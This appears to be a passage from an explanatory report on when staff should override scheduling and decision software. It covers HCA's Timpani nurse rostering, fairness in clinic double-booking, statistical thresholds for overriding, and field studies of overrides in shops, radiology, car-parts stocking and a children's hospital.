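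Appeals and swaps also take up time that HCA's published savings leave out. HealthTrust reports that Timpani cut the time a nurse leader needs for a monthly schedule from 15 hours to three. Schlosser, in *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, gives a figure of 2 to 3 hours per scheduling cycle for a tool, evidently Timpani, used in more than 1,000 nursing departments. These company figures cover managers' time, but the nurses who spoke to Wired say they now spend longer on trades and appeals. If each nurse in a 40-nurse unit spent an extra 20 minutes a month on these, the total would be more than 13 hours, exceeding the 12 hours the manager saved. Nobody has published figures for the nurses' extra time, so the net saving is unknown.

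### How often does Timpani refuse a day off?

HCA told Wired that Timpani schedules nurses, on average, for 1% of the days they have requested off, which nurses call red days. The company had earlier reported meeting 98% of such requests at the first hospitals to use the tool. Barker said that less than a year after Timpani arrived at the Missouri center, essentially every nurse there had been given a shift on a red day, which had previously been unheard of.

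The two accounts are closer than they look, because a small chance of refusal adds up over a year. If a nurse marks n red days and the program refuses each one independently with probability p, the chance of at least one refusal is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A nurse who marks one red day a week marks 52 a year, so a refusal rate of 1% gives a 41% chance of at least one refusal in a year. At three red days a week, the chance is 79%. For 95% of nurses to have had a refusal with only one red day a week, the rate would have to be nearly 6%. Barker's account would therefore fit HCA's average if nurses there marked many red days, or if the center did much worse than the rest of the chain. One center's results could have little effect on the average, which covers more than a hundred hospitals.

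Neither percentage covers Retzloff's main complaint, which was about the shifts she asked to work. A program can leave every red day free and still fill the remaining days with the wrong shifts or with three long shifts in a row.

### Effects on patients and staff

HCA and the nurses also disagree about Timpani's effects. Schlosser wrote that it had increased retention and reduced the use of costly contract nurses. Barker claims that several colleagues quit over the tool and that workplace injuries rose in its first year at the center. Neither of them gives a comparison that would isolate Timpani's effect. Retention might have improved anyway as hospitals recovered from the pandemic, and injuries at a psychiatric center depend partly on which patients it admits.

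Schlosser also reported that over 98% of schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences". This doesn't contradict Retzloff, because a month-long schedule can have a good mix overall and still include a Sunday shift where only one of the five people is experienced. Patients depend on the mix on each shift, so the share of shifts without enough experienced nurses would be a better measure.

There appear to be no independent data on Timpani's outcomes, but HCA is well placed to collect outcome data itself. It already has a system for reporting safety events. Schlosser drew on that system in an interview for KFF, *AI at Scale* (2026), when he said that a different AI tool, for handing patients over between shifts, had cut handover-related reports by 80% in a pilot. In the same interview he called Timpani "a great piece of software" but also "a little bit of a cautionary tale". Because Timpani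 reached hospitals in waves, HCA could compare the change in safety events, injuries and resignations at each hospital that adopted it with the change over the same months at hospitals still waiting. Publishing the results by hospital could also show whether Barker's center was unusual.

Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued in July 2026, alleging that the company fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. She accuses HCA of routinely deleting data that the tool uses to build schedules, which she says prevented audits of how well it worked. HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired published its article. If HCA did delete the data, an investigator could still see who worked a given Sunday but might not be able to find out which nurses were available or whether a better roster was possible.

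Barker's union local, which has about 500 members, has filed a grievance arguing that HCA does not sufficiently honor scheduling preferences, and the case is probably heading for arbitration. National Nurses United says HCA has rejected its requests for information about the technology. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that nurses from HCA hospitals planned a protest in Tampa for December 2, 2026, to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir. The nurses say the tool is meant to cut staffing. HCA calls that a misrepresentation and says it wants the right caregivers available while considering their preferences.

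### Why clinics double-book patients

Clinics schedule patients as well as staff, and patients usually don't know how the program chose their slot. When a patient misses an appointment, the doctor sits idle when they could have seen someone else. Many clinics therefore book two patients into some slots. To help choose those slots, a no-show prediction model estimates each patient's probability of not turning up, using information such as past attendance and how far ahead the patient booked. A scheduling program then looks for the schedule that minimizes a combined total of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

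Suppose a clinic has to fit four patients into three 20-minute slots and double-books the last one. Two of the patients each have a 40% chance of not coming, and the other two each have a 10% chance. If both patients in the last slot come, the doctor sees one of them at random and the other waits 20 minutes. The two patients more likely to miss their appointments will both come with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so if they share the last slot, the expected wait is 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for each possible pairing, and the average wait for patients who turn up.

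| Sharing the last slot | Expected total wait (minutes) | Average wait, high-risk patients | Average wait, low-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high-risk patients | 7.2 | 6 | 0 |
| One of each | 10.8 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Both low-risk patients | 16.2 | 0 | 9 |

A program that minimizes total waiting chooses the first row, which also leaves the doctor with the fewest empty slots. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, a high-risk patient who comes to the clinic waits six minutes on average, while a low-risk patient doesn't wait at all.

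People miss appointments because of things like unreliable buses, jobs that don't allow time off and a lack of childcare, so a high predicted risk of missing one is often associated with poverty, and in some places with race. The extra waiting caused by double-booking then falls mainly on already disadvantaged patients. Leaving race out of the data may not help much, since past attendance can correlate with it. Long waits may also discourage patients from coming back, which would raise their predicted risk and make them more likely to be double-booked again.

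### Changing what the program minimizes

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher no-show rate than other patients. They found that combining no-show predictions with the usual scheduling objective made Black patients wait longer. They then changed the objective to minimize the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, rather than everyone's total waiting time, while still counting the doctor's idle time and overtime.

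In the four-patient example, this change would select the second row. The longer of the two groups' average waits falls from 6 minutes to 4.5, but the total wait rises from 7.2 minutes to 10.8. Samorani and colleagues' method achieved a much better tradeoff, eliminating the racial gap with no significant increase in the schedule's overall cost. A full clinic day offers far more possible arrangements than three slots do, which may explain the difference. They tested the method on simulated data and on the clinic's records, so the result doesn't show how patients fared in a clinic that adopted the schedules.

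### Staff who move a double-booked patient

A receptionist could also fix some of these bookings by hand. Suppose one of the two high-risk patients phones to say that her sister will drive her, so she is certain to come. The program still gives her a 40% risk of not coming and has put her in the shared slot with the other high-risk patient. With the receptionist's information, the expected wait there is 0.6 × 20 = 12 minutes. Swapping her with a low-risk patient reduces it to 10.8 minutes and also makes an empty slot less likely. The override would therefore improve the schedule even by the program's own measure.

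If the patient had only complained about waiting last time, the same swap would raise the expected total wait from 7.2 minutes to 10.8 and shift some of the waiting to someone else. The swap might still be right, for instance if she was in pain, but staff would then have to justify it by her welfare rather than by a better forecast.

Evidence seems to be lacking on how often clinic staff make such changes and why. Samorani and colleagues compared computer-generated schedules and did not study receptionists. Manual changes might not reduce the racial gap, because staff who move only the patients who ask may help those most confident about asking.

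## When should an override beat the software?

An override beats the software when the harm it avoids is worth more than the extra cost. Suppose the software picks plan A because A has the lowest measured cost C, such as minutes of driving or penalty points, and a member of staff prefers plan B. Let H be harm that the software's model leaves out, such as fatigue, and let w be the weight that converts a unit of that harm into units of cost. Plan B is better overall if

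C(B) − C(A) < w[H(A) − H(B)].

The left side is how much the override raises the software's penalty, and the right side is the value of the harm the override avoids. In the four-nurse example, the charge nurse raised the penalty from 10 points to 30 by giving Ana the night off. That was right only if sparing Ana a second night was worth more than 20 points, after subtracting any harm to Ben or his patients not already covered by the penalty for a missing nurse.

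### Where gains and losses come from

Staff can improve on the software's plan when the software lacks a relevant fact, lacks a goal or makes a wrong forecast. Ana's sleepless day was a fact missing from the roster program's data. The program did have a record of her Monday night shift, but it lacked the goal of avoiding consecutive nights, because its objective function had no penalty for them. A forecast can be wrong even when the software has the right goal and the right kind of data, as when it predicts 24 patients for a clinic and 36 arrive.

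A driver who avoids a road they know is closed saves actual minutes, so the override looks good in the records even by the software's measure. An override that serves a goal the software leaves out usually looks worse by that measure, even when it is the right decision.

Even without private information, staff have some reason to doubt the software's figure for C. When a program picks the lowest of many predicted costs, it tends to pick a plan whose cost it has underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for any decision based on ranking uncertain estimates. Plan A will therefore often cost more than predicted, and the true cost of switching to B may be lower than the software's figure.

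Overrides can also do harm when staff make noisy judgments, act out of self-interest or can't see how the override affects other people. Noisy judgment means treating a chance impression as information. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) concluded that this was a key problem in judges' bail decisions.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) models managers who can overrule a job test and may do so out of self-interest. A manager values a candidate at (1 − k)a + kb, where a is the candidate's worth to the firm, b is the candidate's appeal to the manager for other reasons, and k is the manager's bias, from 0 (only the firm's interest counts) to 1 (it doesn't count at all). The term kb can also represent honest mistakes, such as overconfidence after an interview. A driver who calls a street dangerous when the real objection is its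 distance from home has a high k.

Self-interest can also lead to too few overrides. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss if they reject a safe recommendation and things then go wrong. This person may follow the software despite having good reason not to. A dispatcher who expects more blame for a bad override than for following a bad recommendation has the same incentive.

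Even a careful and unselfish person can easily miss how an override affects others. A driver who skips a heavy delivery to a house with a steep staircase may leave it for tomorrow's driver. The harm then belongs in H(B), but today's driver counts it as zero.

### How much should an impression count?

Suppose plan B is 12 measured minutes worse than plan A. Its hidden benefit, w[H(A) − H(B)], is also in minutes and varies from case to case, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. B is therefore actually better in only about 11.5% of cases. The worker can't see the hidden benefit but has an impression of it, which equals the true benefit plus an error that is independent of the benefit and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

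It seems natural to override whenever the impression exceeds 12 minutes. The trouble is that a large impression usually reflects both a real benefit and an error in the same direction. The best estimate multiplies the impression s by the share of its variance that comes from the real benefit:

expected benefit = s × 10² / (10² + 10²) = s/2.

The impression should count for half. Overriding pays only when s/2 is more than 12, which means an impression of more than 24 minutes.

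To compare the two rules, let the worker override whenever s exceeds some threshold t. Impressions have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.14 minutes. Write φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a point. The share of cases in which the worker overrides is then 1 − Φ(t/14.14). Averaged over all decisions, with zero for the cases left alone, the hidden benefit obtained is half of 14.14 × φ(t/14.14). Each override costs 12 minutes, so the average gain per decision is

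G(t) = 7.07 φ(t/14.14) − 12[1 − Φ(t/14.14)].

For the two thresholds, this gives

G(12) = 7.07 × 0.278 − 12 × 0.198 = 1.97 − 2.38 = −0.41

G(24) = 7.07 × 0.0945 − 12 × 0.0448 = 0.67 − 0.54 = 0.13.

| Override when the impression exceeds | Share of cases overridden | Average hidden benefit of each override | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 19.8% | 9.9 minutes | −0.41 minutes |
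| 24 minutes | 4.5% | 14.9 minutes | 0.13 minutes |

The worker who takes impressions at face value does worse than one who never overrides. A worker who could see the hidden benefit exactly would gain 0.56 minutes per decision, and even the better rule captures less than a quarter of that.

The right threshold depends on how well the worker can judge the case. If the error in the worker's impression had a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the impression would count for four fifths and the threshold would fall to 15 minutes. If the standard deviation were 20 minutes, the impression would count for one fifth and the threshold would be 60 minutes, which an impression would almost never reach. A charge nurse who has just spoken to Ana should therefore override more readily than a manager who sees only her name on a list.

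The threshold also depends on the software's usual faults. If it leaves out breaks, plans that include a break may have an average hidden benefit of 6 minutes instead of zero. The best estimate then becomes 6 + (s − 6)/2, and an impression of 18 minutes is enough to justify an override. Smith and Winkler recommend combining an estimate with what is typical in this way, and call it "disciplined skepticism".

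The example assumes that the worker's error is unrelated to anything the software has counted. But a driver's bad feeling about a road may come partly from traffic already counted in the 12 minutes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat a machine's advice as independent of their own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. A driver who did this would count the traffic twice. People may also misjudge when to trust themselves. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites evidence that they rely too much on algorithms when their own insight is most valuable, and too little when it isn't.

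Some workplaces limit how often staff can override, even if the only limit is how many overrides a manager will tolerate. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker in a homelessness service who has a fixed number of overrides per period. The best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later. If the worker in the example had one override for a shift of 20 such decisions, the threshold would start at about 27.6 minutes and fall to 24 by the last decision. Saving overrides matters more when most gains are small and a few are very large.

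### Human limits on the software's output

Staff often accept the software's number unless it passes some limit, and then they use the limit. This rule is simpler than weighing each case. Chen, Hu and Li analyze it in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022). In their example, software recommends a fuel price of $5.10 a gallon, but the station manager won't go above $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80.

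Let a be the software's number, h the manager's upper limit and x* the best decision, which neither of them knows. The manager uses whichever of a and h is smaller. If l(x) is the loss from choosing x, and this loss never shrinks as x moves further from x*, then the average benefit of having the limit is

E[(l(a) − l(h)) × 1(h ≤ a)],

where the last term is 1 when the limit applies and 0 otherwise. As in the worked example, only the cases that the person changes affect the result. A limit that is always at or above x* can never do harm, but if it is far above, it rarely does any good either. A limit below x* can replace a good recommendation with a worse one.

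A minimum works the same way. Suppose a charge nurse insists on at least five nurses every Sunday and the software recommends four. The rule helps if the ward needs six nurses, but schedules one too many if it needs four.

Chen and colleagues show that such limits become harder to justify as the software gets more data. Suppose the software estimates average daily demand from n past days, and demand varies with standard deviation σ. A fixed upper limit is sure to help if, in the cases where it is too low, its average squared error is no more than σ²/(2n). If σ is 10 patients, the limit's typical error in those cases can be up to about 2.2 patients with 10 days of data, but only about 0.22 with 1,000 days, and few people's rules of thumb are that accurate.

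This result holds only if the software's estimates approach the right answer as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues identify three situations in which they don't: the software lacks information about the setting, such as a competitor's prices; it assumes the wrong mathematical relationship; or its data contain systematic errors. For example, if a fault deletes ten patients from a clinic's records on one day in five, the forecasts will be two patients too low on average, however many years of records the clinic has. If true demand never falls below 20, their result implies that setting a minimum forecast of up to 22 can't increase the error and will often reduce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better statistical methods might also catch the fault.

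Those situations correspond to missing facts and wrong forecasts. The model doesn't cover missing goals, because it assumes that the person and the software share one loss function. Chen and colleagues leave fairness and ethical reasons for intervening to future research, so their conclusion about large datasets doesn't carry over to many welfare overrides. For example, a million more travel times would improve the prediction of how long a route takes, but they wouldn't show whether the driver had time to use a toilet.

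### Who should set the weight?

More data will not settle w either, because it depends on how much delay or expense is worth accepting to spare someone harm. The penalties in the roster example already reflect such a judgment, since three refused days off count as much as one missing nurse. Leaving a harm out of the model gives it a weight of zero.

The employer pays for extra minutes but doesn't feel the fatigue, so it may set w too low. Workers may set it too high for the opposite reason. Patients and customers bear some of the harm from both the extra minutes and the fatigue, but they seldom have a say.

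People who care only about welfare can disagree too. In the homelessness services that Pokharel and colleagues describe, the official rule gives scarce housing to the most vulnerable household. But caseworkers are held accountable for whether households stay housed, which favors those who would benefit most. In their model, an override is a gain when it raises total welfare. Someone who believes the neediest should come first could count the same override as a loss.

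A sensible arrangement is for the organization to agree on w in advance with the people who bear the harm, and for staff to judge H on the spot. Staff know the facts of the case, but if each of them also chose w, a tired nurse's chance of relief would depend on who was in charge that night. Some harms should be ruled out by hard constraints, such as a legal limit on working hours, so that no saving in minutes can outweigh them.

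Even with an agreed value for w, someone still has to assess the possible harm each time. In the Lucas Pollard case, the end-of-shift policy reflected a decision about how much the crews' rest was worth, but nobody reassessed how the cancellation might harm the patient.

### Why a good override can look like a bad one

If plan A truly minimizes C, no override can lower C. A study that measures only C must therefore find that welfare overrides do harm or, at best, make no difference, and that the best worker is always the one who never overrides. The worker who sensibly overrides only when their impression reaches 24 minutes does so in 4.5% of cases, adding 12 minutes to C each time. The study would record a loss of 0.54 minutes per decision for this worker, although the true result is a gain of 0.13 minutes.

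*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls it "omitted payoffs bias" when people care about things that the measured target leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem with judges. The algorithm predicted overall crime risk, but judges may care about racial inequities or about violent crime in particular. The Shanghai courier study has the same problem because it counted only minutes.

A finding that overrides reduce actual cost is more informative, because it means that plan A didn't minimize C and staff must have corrected a forecast or supplied a missing fact. If overrides raise C, staff could have either judged badly or achieved something the study didn't measure.

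### Why overridden cases are a poor comparison

Comparing overridden cases with untouched ones is also misleading, because staff override unusual cases. Suppose a driver follows the planned route on ordinary days and finishes 10 minutes late. On icy days she changes the route and finishes 30 minutes late, but the planned route would have made her 45 minutes late. Her overrides appear to add 20 minutes to her delay, when they actually cut it by 15. If she changed her route only on quiet days, the comparison could instead make her overrides look better than they are.

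Nobody observes the 45 minutes, because she didn't take the planned route. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Adjusting for recorded weather may help, but not if she changed the route because of unrecorded ice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses how a decision-maker's unrecorded information compounds the problem. Disagreement with a model may therefore reflect poor human decisions, or good ones based on facts or goals missing from the data, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains.

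### Designs that avoid the problem

Random assignment solves the selection problem because chance, rather than staff, determines which cases fall in each group. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly decided whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation at each bail hearing. They compared all the hearings in each group, including those where the judge agreed with the algorithm. From this comparison they could estimate how much the recommendations changed the judge's error rate and put bounds on how well the algorithm would have done alone. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

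A similar trial could measure the value of overrides in scheduling. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) splits the result of a recommendation system into what would happen if everyone followed it and the gain or loss from people's own responses. A hospital could estimate that gain or loss by randomly choosing which wards let managers change the software's roster and which don't, then comparing all shifts in both groups. Blocking every override could hurt someone, so a safer trial would allow emergency changes in every ward and vary only how easy it is to make other changes.

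Dividing the difference between the wards by the share of shifts that managers changed would give the effect per override only if the right to override affected the wards through those changes alone. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that this kind of assumption fails when people's effort changes too. For example, nurses who know their manager can fix a bad roster might work harder on every shift.

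Randomizing case by case also fails if people adapt to the software. A dispatcher who sees recommendations on half of all calls may start to trust them too much, or to ignore them, and that habit can affect how they handle the other calls. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose randomizing people instead, so that some always have the software, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. This separates the effect of first using the software from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it. Non-random studies have a related weakness. Most treat a person's tendency to follow recommendations as fixed, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025).

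Where a trial is impossible, researchers can look for assignments that are close to random. Courts often assign cases to judges this way. Kleinberg and colleagues use such assignments to study bail decisions, as do Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Emergency calls that go to whichever dispatcher is free might offer the same opportunity. Researchers would compare all the calls of dispatchers who override often with all the calls of those who seldom do.

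Hoffman and colleagues compared managers for a similar reason. In their model, managers who often overrule the test may be either biased or well informed, and the number of exceptions alone isn't enough to tell which. In the data from 15 firms, managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

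The comparison depends on the managers having faced similar circumstances. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and adjusted for the number of exceptions possible in each applicant pool. The average manager hired from 18 pools, which helped to even out months when the top-scoring applicants were weak by chance. However, the data did not include job offers, so a manager whose first choice had declined could appear to have overruled the test.

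They also checked whether managers were giving up longer job tenure to get more productive workers, and found no sign of this in output per hour. A study of welfare overrides would similarly need to measure injuries, missed breaks or patients' waiting times, because even with random assignment it would miss any benefit it didn't measure.

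## How have overrides changed measured performance?

Overrides have raised measured performance in some workplaces and lowered it in others. At one car-parts retailer, merchants who overruled a stocking tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. In a later experiment in the same trade, merchants who corrected the forecasts behind a stocking tool raised profitability by 4.92%. Other field studies cover shop rosters, the order in which doctors read scans, and the choice of doctor for hospital patients. Most measure speed, productivity or profit. Only the study of hospital patients measures harm to anyone, and none isolates overrides that staff made for someone's welfare.

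### Store managers who change labor schedules

*Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) is the study closest to this subject. It became the first chapter of Kwon's dissertation. According to the dissertation's abstract, store managers can increase labor productivity by overriding their scheduling tool. The abstract doesn't give the size of the increase or identify which overrides helped, so the claim could be true even if many other overrides lowered productivity.

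A gain in productivity may also have little to do with welfare. Suppose a shop takes $4,000 during a shift with 20 hours of labor, so sales per labor hour are $200. If the manager cuts four hours and loses $400 in sales, sales per labor hour rise to $225. If the manager adds four hours so that nobody closes alone at night, and sales stay the same, they fall to about $167. Measured by sales per labor hour, the first override looks better, although the second is the one made for welfare.

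C5i's *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain* gives some idea of why managers step in. It is a blog post about a webinar with Raman, who advises C5i, an analytics firm that sells to retailers, so its figures are weaker evidence than a published study. According to the post, labor forecasts are off by less than 1% over a year but by up to 50% for a single hour. Both figures can be right, because errors in different hours partly cancel out. A shop that opens 14 hours a day is open for 5,110 hours a year. If the hourly errors were independent and typically 50%, the error for the whole year would be about

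50% / √5,110 = 0.7%.

The software can therefore get the annual labor budget almost exactly right and still schedule one cashier for a Saturday evening that needs two. A manager who knows about a rival's promotion or a street festival might be able to correct that evening's forecast.

The post also reports that about 10% of workers don't turn up for their shifts. If absences were independent, a shift of five people would be complete only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Managers have to fill the gaps in the other shifts, however good the forecast was. C5i says managers override scheduling systems 66% of the time but doesn't explain whether this counts shifts, days or whole schedules. A high override rate alone doesn't show that managers distrust the software or know better.

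### Radiologists who reorder their queue

In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) analyzed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who received scans in a prescribed order but could read them in a different one. Their employer was a large outsourced radiology firm, according to the jobs website Local Job Network. The radiologists tended to pick scans they expected to finish quickly, or scans similar to the one they had just read. On average, departing from the prescribed order slowed them down.

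Doctors don't pick scans at random, so a simple comparison of reading times would be distorted. But the firm assigned scans to queues at random, so chance determined whether a queue contained a very short scan or one similar to the scan just read. Doctors departed from the order more often when the queue contained such a scan. Ibanez and colleagues used these chance differences between queues to estimate how departing from the order affected reading time. Their method assumes that having such a scan in the queue affects reading time only through the doctor's choice of what to read.

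A table in the online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues gives estimates that can be used to calculate the size of the loss. The estimates are for a doctor who has not yet read any scans for the firm, and they adjust for the type of scan and the number of images. They compare each choice with taking the first scan in the queue when that scan is neither the shortest nor similar to the previous one.

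| Scan the doctor reads | Change in reading time |
|---|---|
| First in the queue, similar to the previous scan by chance | 1.0% shorter |
| Another scan, similar to the previous one | 5.4% longer |
| Another scan, neither similar nor the shortest | 8.3% longer |
| Another scan, the shortest in the queue | 14.1% longer |

Reading similar scans in a row saves a little time, but only when they arrive in that order. A doctor who searches for a similar scan loses more time than the repetition saves, probably because choosing takes time. If a scan normally takes ten minutes, an 8.3% loss is about 50 seconds, which is plausible for looking down a list and deciding.

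Across the checks in the appendix, the basic loss for a new doctor ranges from about 5% to 11%. It is nearly the same whether the researchers count a gap of 20 minutes or eight hours as a break between shifts. After a doctor picks the shortest scan, the next one also takes about 3% longer to read, and the effect fades over the following two. The Shanghai couriers, who favored the nearest stop, may have made a similar mistake.

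Experienced doctors departed from the order more often. They chose better when they did and lost less time, but they still lost some. In the check that measures experience by the number of scans a doctor has read, the 8.3% loss shrinks only to about 6.7% after 50,000 scans. If the trend continued in a straight line, a doctor would need more than 200,000 scans to break even.

These results concern reading time, not patients' waiting time. Suppose three scans are waiting, and they take 12, 8 and 4 minutes to read, in queue order. A doctor who follows the queue finishes them after 12, 20 and 24 minutes, for an average wait of 18.7 minutes. If the doctor reads the shortest first, and each choice out of order adds 14% to that scan's reading time, the scans are ready after about 4.6, 13.7 and 25.7 minutes. The average wait falls to 14.6 minutes, even though the doctor takes longer to read all three.

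The patient with the long scan now waits almost 26 minutes instead of 12, which could be dangerous if that patient is the sickest. If new scans keep arriving, the slower pace will also eventually lengthen the queue. So the loss of productivity doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off. The estimates also don't show whether a doctor who picked an easy scan was tired and needed one.

### Two experiments with car parts

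Retailers have tested overrides more directly than hospitals have, although the overrides concerned stock. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could overrule a data-driven decision tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones.

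An average like this can hide a useful policy. The following figures are invented to show how. Suppose growing products bring in 20% of profit and overrides raise profit on them by 4%, while on everything else overrides cut profit by 8.2%. The overall effect is

0.2 × 4% − 0.8 × 8.2% = −5.8%.

A retailer that allowed overrides only on growing products would gain 0.8% instead of losing 5.8%. Banning all overrides would avoid the 5.8% loss, but the retailer would also miss the 0.8% gain.

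Merchants may have achieved the gains because they knew something about new parts that wasn't in the sales records, such as which repairs local garages had started to do. Another possible explanation is that the tool relied on past sales and so tended to underestimate demand for parts whose sales were rising. Merchants could then improve its decisions just by ordering more of every new part. A retailer could tell these explanations apart by comparing merchants' results with those of a rule that raises all forecasts for new parts by a fixed percentage. If the rule did equally well, the retailer would do better to fix the software than to rely on overrides.

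Kesavan and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested a different kind of override at an American car-parts chain. An algorithm decides how much to stock based on a demand forecast. Merchants could change the forecast, and the algorithm then used the new forecast to set the stock. The merchants' changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

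The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarizes the experiment, reports that the gains were largest for parts with high margins, parts with little sales history and parts from large suppliers. The researchers relate this to a theory that people perform well when they have motivation, opportunity and ability. A merchant plausibly takes more care over a part that earns more, has more room to improve on the software when there is little sales history, and learns more from a large supplier that shares its plans. Of these reasons, only the lack of sales history concerns a weakness in the software's data.

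Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast does not always mean more profit. Suppose a part earns $50 when it sells and costs $5 when it sits unsold, and customers want 11. A store that forecasts and stocks 10 is closer to demand than one that forecasts and stocks 13, but it loses a $50 sale, while the other store loses $10 on two unsold parts.

The two experiments don't establish whether it is better to correct a program's inputs or to override its decisions. Neither compared the two kinds of override side by side, and the merchants were making different decisions in each. The percentages aren't directly comparable either, since they may apply to different products and different measures of profit. Correcting inputs may work better, because a merchant who changes a forecast supplies the missing fact and leaves the arithmetic to the algorithm, which is good at it.

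### From car parts to people

Some of these findings should carry over to rosters. Stocking and rostering tools both start from a demand forecast, and both have less relevant data when something is new. A manager opening a new clinic, or running an existing one in the week a neighboring clinic closes, is in much the same position as a merchant stocking a new part.

In staffing too, some mistakes are worse than others. If a ward needs five nurses, rostering four may do far more harm than rostering six. A charge nurse who always asks for one more than the forecast will often ask for too many. A hospital that graded her only on forecast accuracy would count this against her, even if the extra nurse was a sensible precaution.

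Correcting the input also works for some problems with rosters. In the earlier example of a clinic that expected 24 patients and got 36, a manager who knew about the extra patients could enter the higher number and let the program find the nurses. This would be quicker than moving people by hand, and the program would still check the hard constraints. But no change to the forecast would have given Ana the night off, because the forecast was already right and the program had no penalty for a second night in a row. If changing the forecast is the only override, a manager may enter a false number to get relief for a tired team. The roster might improve, but if the program learned from that number, its next forecast would be based on bad data.

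The biggest difference between overriding a roster and moving a brake pad is that a roster change affects someone's working day, and that person may react in ways that reduce the gain. In another chapter of Kwon's dissertation, Kwon and Raman study how inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence. They argue that such schedules may help managers match staff to demand but can harm employees' well-being and performance. A manager who moves a cashier from Tuesday to Saturday to meet a rush might gain sales that week but lose some of the benefit if the cashier arrives late.

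The amount of notice workers get also affects performance. In *Call to Duty*, Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021) studied servers at a restaurant chain and found that real-time scheduling reduced their productivity by 4.4%, while short-notice scheduling did no harm overall. They suggest that servers on real-time schedules made less effort to sell extra items. The study looked at when managers scheduled people, not whether they had overruled software, so it doesn't measure the effect of overrides. But it suggests that the same roster change could help if a manager makes it several days ahead and hurt if the manager makes it during the shift.

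Profit is also a more complete measure for stocking parts than for rostering staff. Most of what a store loses by stocking the wrong part eventually shows up as missed sales or unsold stock, but when a hospital rosters an exhausted nurse, the harm may fall on the nurse or a patient and never appear in the hospital's accounts.

### Doctors and patients at a children's hospital

Atkinson and Saghafian (2019), in *Who Should See the Patient?*, measured harm to patients. They studied whether a generalist or a specialist took charge of each patient at a children's hospital, using records of more than 4,700 hospitalizations for 73 common diagnoses. They surveyed physicians to establish the routine choice, then compared length of stay, total charges, readmissions within 30 days and adverse events between cases that followed the routine and cases that departed from it.

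The effects varied with the type of diagnosis. For well-defined diagnoses, departing from the routine shortened stays and lowered costs. For diagnoses requiring a lot of patient contact, it reduced costs and adverse events but lengthened stays. For others, including highly complex and resource-intensive ones, it did harm or brought no tangible benefit, and Atkinson and Saghafian conclude that hospitals should enforce the routine.

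The choice of measure matters in the high-contact cases. If the researchers had looked only at length of stay, they would have recorded a loss and missed the drop in adverse events. A hospital manager would still have to decide how many extra bed-days to accept to prevent one adverse event, since other patients could have used those beds.

The routine in this study came from a survey of doctors, so departures from it weren't overrides of software. Not every departure had a protective purpose, since a specialist may have taken a patient only because the generalists were busy. The hospital also didn't assign doctors at random, so patients whose care departed from the routine may have been sicker or healthier in ways the records don't capture. The study resembles a measurement of welfare overrides only in that it measured patient outcomes.

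### Where the gains and losses fell

The studies differ in what staff changed and what the researchers measured, so an average across them would mean little. The table compares the main results.

| Study | What staff changed | Result | Did it measure welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Labor forecasts and schedules in shops | Managers can raise labor productivity | No, productivity |
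| Ibanez and colleagues | Order of reading scans | Slower reading, with smaller losses for experienced doctors | No, speed |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Decisions of a car-parts tool | 5.77% lower profitability, but gains on growing products | No, profit |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Demand forecasts for car parts | 4.92% higher profitability | No, profit |
| Atkinson and Saghafian | Type of doctor for each patient | Better or worse depending on diagnosis and measure | Yes, readmissions and adverse events |

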